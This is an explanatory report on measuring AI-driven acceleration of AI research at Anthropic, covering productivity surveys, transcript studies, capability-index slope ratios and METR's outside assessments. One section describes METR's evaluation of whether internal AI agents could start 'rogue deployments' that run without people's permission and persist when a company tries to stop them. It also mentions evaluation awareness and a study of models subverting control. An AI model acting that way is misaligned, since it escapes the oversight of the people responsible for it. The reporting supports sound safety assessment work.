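Anthropic checks the 50% figure against pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for others to approve. Its engineers merged 67% more of them per day when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. This supports the claim that people produced more, but not that the extra work was as valuable as the rest. Employees estimated that they wouldn't have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, or about 16% of all their work (0.27 × 0.59). If the 50% gain included all of this extra work, and the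 work had no value, the gain in value would have been about 26%.

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview came from a poll of 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. Anthropic says the question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. Read literally, the answer is close to uplift on old tasks, and it implies that work that used to take eight hours would take two with AI. If coding took half of those eight hours, even instant coding would leave four hours of other work, so AI would also have to halve the time spent on planning, meetings and everything else.

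METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now rather than the ones they did before. An engineer who still spends half the day coding but does it seven times as fast gets an uplift of 4 on current tasks but only 1.75 on earlier ones. If METR is right, the fourfold figure would be much less surprising. In April, Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that AI was as useful to Anthropic as making all its employees work about 1.55 times as fast. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat below fourfold.

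### Estimating the time saved from records

Records of work avoid relying on people's memories. METR studied 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven members of its technical staff had produced in January 2026. For each person and day, it took three steps:

1. One language model summarised each transcript, keeping the code changes, and another estimated how long the successful work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI.
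2. METR counted the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several agents were running.
3. METR divided the estimated time without AI by the time the person had spent.

If someone typed messages in 12 ten-minute windows and produced work that would have taken nine hours by hand, their time with AI counts as two hours, a 4.5-fold saving. Across the seven people, savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

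METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the staff's real uplift, partly because they cover only the tasks people chose to do with Claude Code. If someone spends four hours on work that AI makes four times faster and four hours in meetings, the uplift for the whole day is only 2.5. Staff may also be faster at their own specialties than the hypothetical engineer in the comparison. METR asked one person about eight pull requests, and 3.5 of them, about 47% of the estimated time without AI, were work that the person wouldn't otherwise have done.

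The language model's estimates also tend to be high. METR compared them with 34 estimates by staff, and they were usually within a factor of two to three, more often above than below. The measure of time spent with AI is also rough, since a window with one short message counts as ten minutes, while 20 minutes of reading code without typing counts as nothing. The limit is approximate partly for these reasons and partly because the transcripts leave out other uses of AI, which might have saved more time.

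The person with the 13-fold saving averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between about 1.05 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel may explain much of the difference in savings. If so, a trial that makes people do one task at a time could underestimate uplift. But the extra agents may have been doing less valuable work.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It had three language models estimate how long each of 7,524 merged pull requests would have taken one engineer without AI, and used the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each day when any of 41 core contributors worked on the code.

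In the second quarter of 2026, about 8% of these days contained work that would have taken an estimated total of more than 24 hours without assistance. The share had been 2% a year earlier (only two days out of 101) and about 1% in the second half of 2025. The rise since then is fairly convincing, because any constant error in the estimates would affect every quarter.

The level is much less certain. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the models overestimate by a factor of two, a day estimated at 24 hours of work actually contained 12. Epoch AI also divides each pull request's hours evenly among the days on which its author saved changes. A 60-hour change saved on two days therefore adds 30 hours to each, even if the author had been planning it for a week.

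Epoch AI calls its figures an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler. The figures are not an upper bound on what Codex could do. The recorded work came to less than 12 hours on 75% of days in the latest quarter, but the contributors may have spent much of those days on private projects or in meetings.

### What eight times as much code implies

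Anthropic has reported the largest published gain in output. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the number of lines and not their quality.

Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the figure implies for research. The simplest version of the argument uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

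value = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI, which Kwa puts at one half. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, value rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, so Kwa also tried others. If more code is of little use without more thinking, sensible researchers will spend less time coding as it gets faster. They will then produce eight times as much code only if AI makes them extremely fast, and the time they save will go to other work. If code can largely replace other work, they will code for most of the day, and a smaller speedup is enough to explain the same output. Kwa found that these effects almost cancel out:

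| Code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Each can largely replace the other | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The estimate of uplift is therefore stable, but the estimate of coding speed, which is a better indicator of the model's own ability, varies almost fivefold. Anthropic could narrow that range by publishing how much time its researchers now spend coding.

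The result is more sensitive to other assumptions. If coding originally took a third of researchers' time instead of half, the Cobb-Douglas estimate falls to 2 (8^(1/3)). It also falls to 2 if half the code that engineers now merge is padding, because the real increase is then fourfold.

AI probably pads code with some unnecessary lines. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial did tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Adjusting by the middle of that range would reduce Anthropic's increase to about 4.4-fold. Kwa also adjusts for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than important code, and gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. But he doubts that padding explains most of the increase. Output per person had already reached 2.5 times the old level by late 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, and it then rose to 5.8 and 8 times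 without newer models becoming much wordier.

Researchers may also write code that hardly helps their research, because it takes little effort or they enjoy it. These reductions multiply. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of what remains is nearly worthless, eight times as much code counts as about 2.7 times as much, and the uplift falls to about 1.6. But the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. If AI also makes that work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's first estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

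Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely. Others at METR disagree, and their caution seems justified because his conclusion rests on one measure of output and a guess about how researchers used to spend their time. Even an uplift of 2.8 wouldn't necessarily double the pace of the company's research, which also depends on computing power. Anthropic reports that human code review has also become a bottleneck, as Chen and Stratton found at other firms.

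### How much models do without help

Some of the most quoted figures measure only the share of code that AI writes. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive gave that figure in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, and said engineers approved the code. An engineer who dictates every function can report that AI wrote all their code, and so can one who sets a goal in the morning and returns in the evening, but only the second has shown that the model can work alone.

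Measures of usage have the same problem. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Neither figure can be converted into an amount of research, because an agent can run for eight hours without making progress or finish a week's work in one hour.

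Uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI comes closer to bounding autonomy. The share of a job that a model could do alone is f = (1 − R) / (1 − k), where R is the time the same work takes with AI divided by the time it takes without, and k is the fraction of a task's original time needed to instruct the model and check its work. For the engineer whose coding became ten times faster, R is 0.55. If k is 0.1, f is 50%, which is correct because coding was half the job. Applying the formula to the work the engineer now does in a day would give 91%, which is the model's share of work that would take 44 hours by hand. The engineer would never have done most of that work without AI.

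For the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, the formula puts the model's share of the work at 83% if supervision takes a tenth of the original time, and at 100% if it takes a quarter. Taken at face value, the gain is therefore consistent with a model that does the whole job but needs a lot of checking. If the real uplift is lower, as Anthropic expects, the share is lower too, but evaluators still have to measure supervision time to calculate it.

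Records of when people step in are more direct evidence. In the six months before OpenAI published its figures, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of these interventions may have been unnecessary, so they don't prove that the model would have failed. Agents completed the rest without any intervention, which shows that they can sometimes do that much work alone. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted as successes only those that needed no corrections.

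People delegate the tasks they expect a model to manage, so neither company's figures alone can set an upper limit on what models can do. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, more than half of the staff said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. Some took "fully delegate" to mean that the work needed no checking, so the model may have been able to do much more. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a tiny share of its agents' output, but this could be either because agents plan badly or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves. A developer could test which explanation is right by giving agents a random sample of its researchers' tasks, including ones that nobody would normally delegate.

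Anthropic has also compared models with researchers on individual decisions. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had made a poor choice, and had models suggest the next step based on the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The second result is better evidence of a limit because it compares models with researchers' good choices. But it covers only single steps, and a model that usually chooses a worse next step might still reach the same result by trying many more of them.

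## Trends in capability indices as a sign of acceleration

If models were already doing much of the work of AI research, new models should be improving faster than older ones did. Evaluators can check for this speedup without knowing which parts of the research the models did. A steady rate of improvement is evidence that earlier models had not taken over the research. This evidence is also directly relevant to Anthropic's condition about doubling the rate of progress.

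Evaluators use a capability index to measure the rate of progress over several years because its scale can still measure improvement after models reach the top scores on single benchmarks.

### How an index puts models on one scale

Epoch AI calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. The method, which Ho and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, resembles item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

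expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its score on the index), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, choosing the values that best reproduce models' actual scores. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention.

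In an example with invented scores, benchmark A has a difficulty of 130 and a steepness of 0.1, and an older model scores 73% on it. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so the model's capability is 1 / 0.1 = 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, or 140. The same model scores 27% on benchmark B. If B is equally steep, its difficulty is 10 points above the model's capability, or 150.

A newer model gets nearly everything on A right, so A can't show how much better it is. But it scores 60% on B, which puts it at 154, about 4 points above B's difficulty. That is 14 points above the older model, and the two can be compared because the older model took both tests.

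### Comparing the slopes before and after a date

Ho and colleagues proposed using the index to detect sudden accelerations, including any caused by automating AI research. The evaluator chooses a break date, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that scores rose twice as fast after the break date.

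Suppose a company releases a model every six months, again with invented scores:

| Months since the first model | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 130 | 136 | 142 | 148 | 160 |

The first four models gain 12 points a year. If the evaluator puts the break at month 18, the later slope is 24 points a year, or 2 times the earlier slope. With the break at month 12 it is 1.5 times the earlier slope, and at month 6 it is 1.3 times (the model at the break counts in both lines). The data are the same each time, and the whole difference comes from one unusually good model.

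The next release helps to show whether the company sped up or made a single jump. If it scores 172 in month 30, the ratio for a break at month 18 stays at 2, and the faster pace looks real. If it scores 166, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the company is back to gaining 12 points a year.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the AECI, in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and tests appear in both sets of data, so AECI scores aren't comparable with those on the public index.

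To fit the trend, Anthropic used only the best-scoring settings of each model and left out models that didn't improve on its previous best. It tried the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. Because these breaks are so close to the end, the later line is fitted to only a few models, as in the invented example.

The company tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as of each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. It worried most about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of the available benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which made its score less precise.

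Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upwards but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. One reason was its argument that faster work doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Its other main reason was that it could trace the gains to particular advances by its researchers. The people involved said in interviews that they had made these advances without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive.

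Anthropic decided in June that the next frontier model, Claude Mythos 5, supported this conclusion. Mythos 5 was above the old trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been. The company argued that the gap should have grown if AI had started a cycle in which each model sped up work on the next. In September, Anthropic said the same of Mythos 5.1 and described Mythos Preview's jump as a one-time event.

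| Model | System card | AECI score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (highest version) | June | 158.91 | 156.19 to 162.84 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 161.29 | 157.32 to 165.39 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

A few months of these scores are weak evidence that growth had returned to its old rate. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic's best score rose by 32 points, or about 14 a year. Three months at that rate would add 3.6 points, and three months at double the rate would add 7. The intervals around the scores are 7 to 11 points wide, and the score for Mythos 5 moved by 1.8 points only because Anthropic recalculated the index with updated data. The evidence is weak even though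 some of the error affects all the models alike, which makes the differences between them more certain than the individual intervals suggest.

### METR's estimate of November 2026

In November, METR came to a different conclusion about the trend, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data on both released and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

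| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The lowest of the alternative results is close to no acceleration. But an evaluator can't rule out a doubling unless the upper end of the range is below 2, and METR's main interval extends to 2.8.

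Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could still believe in a single jump at Mythos Preview, but that the unreleased ones make this hard to believe. He says that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to 1.9. An outsider who tracked only public releases would therefore have underestimated the acceleration.

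METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. In a simplified case, a 3-point error in one model's score would be enough to explain the gap. If Anthropic's scores rose by 12 points a year for the 19 months before October 2025, a gain of 19 points, and then by 22.8 points in the following year, the ratio is 1.9. If the model at the October 2025 break should have scored 3 points higher, the earlier gain becomes 22 points, the later gain falls to 19.8, and the ratio drops to about 1.4.

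The other reading is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If tuning made competitors' scores rise too quickly in the earlier period, including them would make the old trend too steep and hide some of the acceleration. On this reading, 1.9 is closer to the truth. Anthropic may also have been catching up with other companies, in which case its progress could accelerate more than the field's.

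### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure as they can check a trend's slope.

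Under this guess, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, and other factors contribute the rest. AI alone would then speed up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be for AI to double the rate of progress. She did not take part in her METR colleagues' assessment or see the redacted parts. Her calculation has three steps:

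1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, which allows for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so it takes between 4 (2²) and 9 (3²) times as much labour.
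3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, the gain in labour has to keep growing, so Cotra thinks that by now it may need to be about tenfold.

This agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff of about a 12-fold gain from internal models, although such reports have been too high before. But Anthropic's estimate in April implied that doubling the pace would take roughly a 40-fold gain. The two estimates differ by a factor of four or more because they make different assumptions about how much extra labour helps when computing power is limited. An evaluator's conclusions about what models can do are subject to all of that uncertainty if they are inferred from the slope.

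Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the acceleration counts against the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks. Those claims imply that extra labour shouldn't help much unless computing power also grows faster, but the pace of progress roughly doubled without any acceleration in compute. He acknowledges that bottlenecks could still appear later and that his argument depends on AI having caused the acceleration. Anyone who doubts that AI caused it has to conclude instead that the same amount of effort now produces more progress.

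### Other things that can bend the trend

The most obvious alternative explanation is computing power. A company that suddenly trained a much larger model would see its scores jump even if AI had contributed nothing to the research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain what it found at Anthropic. An outsider who didn't know how much compute each model used could not have ruled out that explanation.

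The effects of new training methods are harder to separate from AI's contribution, and new methods have changed the slope of the trend before. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked which best predicted scores over the following six months.

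Every measure except WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

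A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, so they showed no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't concentrated on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that AI assistance can't have caused the ECI's acceleration in 2024, which by his estimate came at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers much. He suspects that companies are rapidly expanding their use of expensive methods from a very low base. The essay *METR Time Horizons* similarly expects the faster pace to last only until reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. A company that raises that share from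 5% to 50% increases it tenfold, but can then at most double it.

This objection is strong against anyone who treats every upward bend as a sign of automation, but weaker against METR's estimate. METR's baseline begins in March 2024 and already includes the first reasoning models, so the switch to reasoning can't by itself explain why progress sped up again after October 2025. A further expansion of reinforcement learning might explain part of the speedup, and Davidson attributes some of the recent gains to that method.

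Tuning to benchmarks can also distort the trend. Developers put most effort into skills that software can check, and METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks. If a company shifts its training towards coding and its index contains a lot of coding, the score will rise faster even if the models improve no faster at anything else. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that results on METR's tasks correlate well with the AECI, as one would expect if both depend heavily on agentic coding. Acceleration in both is therefore less convincing than acceleration in two unrelated measures would be.

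A single number can't fully describe abilities that develop unevenly. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives the example of people who score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles but close to chance on the difficult science questions in GPQA, while many models do the opposite. One scale can't put both groups in the right order on both tests, so the essay uses four.

The size of a slope ratio also depends on the scale. In the logistic formula with a steepness of 0.1, improving from 50% to 73% takes 10 points, and so does improving from 73% to 88%. Another reasonable curve could make the second step larger or smaller, which would change the ratio even if the test results stayed the same.

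Finally, choosing the break date after looking at the scores, and placing it where they turn upwards, tends to exaggerate the change. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its method assumes one sudden break, while a real acceleration might be gradual. If AI's contribution grows a little with every model, a straight line fitted to the whole period after the break gives the average rate of improvement, which is lower than the current rate.

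### Why a steady trend is limited reassurance

Many of these problems can produce a false alarm, which is the safer kind of error for an upper bound. But a steady trend can also give false reassurance. If each new improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may have to do more and more of the research just to keep progress at the same rate. Anthropic said in September that internal use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining the current pace. It deliberately defined its threshold so that this doesn't count as acceleration, but models could be doing a large part of the research even when the trend is steady.

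Even full automation of AI research might not steepen the trend much. Davidson expects that it would make progress two to three times as fast, before counting any further speedup from better models accelerating research. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 overlaps with that range. The slope alone therefore doesn't clearly distinguish a company whose researchers have become much faster from one that no longer needs them, though evaluators have good evidence from other sources that people at Anthropic still direct the research.

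The signal also arrives late. As Anthropic pointed out in April, the scores leading up to a new model reflect help from earlier models, so they contain no evidence about what the new one will do for research. Suppose that a model starts helping researchers in January and that their work goes into a successor that finishes training in September. The evaluator gets the first relevant score eight months later and needs at least one more model to tell a jump from a lasting change. On METR's latest trend, time horizons grow more than fourfold in eight months. METR estimates that the break came in October 2025, and it published that estimate 13 months afterwards.

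On September 22, 2026, about six weeks before METR published, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. Earlier that month, it had warned that it would have difficulty measuring very recent acceleration. The company also tracks leading indicators that may give earlier warning, but removed many of them from its public risk report because they are commercially sensitive.

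## Outside assessments with access to company data

Anthropic leaves many of its leading indicators out of its public risk reports, but it has shown some of its confidential data to outside assessors. These assessors can also study unreleased models, see how staff use them and interview the people who build them. They combine this evidence into a judgement, which the public has to decide how much to trust without seeing most of the evidence.

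### What company data adds

An upper bound has to cover a developer's most capable model, even if nobody outside the company has used it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before the public gets it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everything the model does. Another problem is evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

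*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one of the most useful internal dates in METR's work at Anthropic was the day a model became available to most employees. An outsider who tracks public releases places every model too late on the trend. If the delay between internal availability and public release is constant, the slope is still right. But if the delay grows from one month to four over a year, 12 months of progress appears to take 15, and the company seems to be improving 20% more slowly than it is.

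Company data can also help explain why a trend has changed. An assessor who sees staff numbers, computing budgets and records of AI use can rule out some possible causes.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public version would leave out. The following month, METR (2025) described plans to extend risk assessment across the industry.

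The METR Frontier Risk Report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

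In the assessment, METR examined whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission, and keep it going when the company tried to stop it. METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. The evidence on means concerns autonomous capability, because it covers what the agents are able to do. Motive and opportunity depend on the agents' intentions and the company's safeguards.

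METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The limit on robustness is an upper bound. METR could not have established it from task suites alone, because the best models were already close to the top of its suite. It also used the companies' information, published system cards and its own open-ended challenges, in which agents had done badly at strategy and stealth. A rogue deployment would need both to survive for long, so these failures are more relevant to the upper bound than another software score.

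The absence of incidents is weaker evidence of safety for a model used only inside a company than for one released to the public. Months of public use helped convince METR that Opus 4.6 posed little risk, but only the company can observe an internal model. If the company reports no incidents, an assessor has to ask whether it would have noticed one and disclosed it.

Missing information in the public report is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Until a company approved the use of its information, METR let it withdraw without any announcement, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that several interesting supporting details had been removed without a note.

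METR published the report on May 19, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. At the rate of its latest trend, the best models' time horizons would have grown by about half in that time. METR expected plausible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

### Two versions of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026. The 186-page report covers February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

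Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading, found the company noticeably less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on LessWrong, adds that Anthropic's own data showed capabilities growing faster than linearly, but not fast enough to meet the company's definition of a doubling.

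METR also read a private version, which was less definite. As Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

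At 1.97 times the old pace, two years of progress takes about a year and six days. No measurement of AI research is precise enough to distinguish that from a doubling. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but did not reveal that the company's plausible range extended above 2.

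### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined the question in more depth between August 12 and October 29. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. The work took roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with the three working days that the UK AI Security Institute had with an early version of Opus 4.6. METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

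Anthropic provided metrics on different stages of training, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, called this access unprecedented. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests.

METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic didn't offer. In the spring METR had tested the companies' internal models, but in the autumn it relied on Anthropic's scores. This could distort the trend. If Anthropic tested its newest models with better scaffolds than it had used for older ones, part of the apparent acceleration would come from better testing.

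The interviews helped METR judge what was causing the acceleration, though staff disagreed. According to Brinsa, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The 12-fold gain staff reported came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Staff also described early signs of AI working more autonomously on some parts of model training, which is more relevant to an upper bound on what AI can do on its own than how fast people feel they work.

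METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, though not everyone on the team agreed. Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Whether the threshold had been crossed

On November 5, METR published its review of the August report alongside this assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives.

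The next day, Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. She had not seen the unredacted report. Her argument was that METR's public findings met both parts of Anthropic's definition: progress was about twice as fast, and automation was probably the main reason it was still going at that pace. This is how the positions changed over three months:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
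|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's public risk report | Faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August | Anthropic's private version | Just below 2, though more than 2 is plausible |
| September 22 | Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling due to AI |
| Early November | Anthropic's filing for its share sale | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR | July models had plausibly crossed it |
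| November 6 | Cotra | Already crossed |
| November 10 | Anthropic's securities filing | Threshold met |

METR's slope estimate of 1.9 doesn't settle the dispute by itself. If the uncertainty around it is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and its spread matches the published interval of 1.5 to 2.8, there is about a 37% chance that the true ratio is 2 or more. The estimate therefore neither establishes a doubling nor comes close to ruling one out. METR also used evidence that readers can't see to reach its overall judgement of "about 2".

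The ratio also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's definition uses the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, while METR compared recent growth with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. If the company's fastest sustained pace was 20% above that average, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. But AI was already helping with some research by 2025, so the pace without it may have been slower than the average, which would raise the ratio.

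Anthropic also compares its progress with what it would expect if AI contributed little. METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration implies that hiring and other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.18 times its old rate. Since the total pace is 1.9 times the old rate, AI would be making progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 / 1.18). If AI's share stayed at 80%, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate for AI to double progress by this measure. METR would not have been surprised by a total as high as 3 times the old rate.

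Anthropic's threshold also covers a doubling that the company expects but hasn't yet observed. This makes the threshold easier to cross, and Anthropic's November declaration relied partly on such an expectation. For July, METR's "plausible" seems the most that the public evidence can support. Cotra's stronger claim was about the autumn, and Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days, though not purely from measurements.

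### Terms of access at Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, while METR's assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team and compares such evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

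OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access on September 12. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, and two other AI research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilots much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the promise remained unmet.

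Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms of access and states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which Apollo will study whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
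|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
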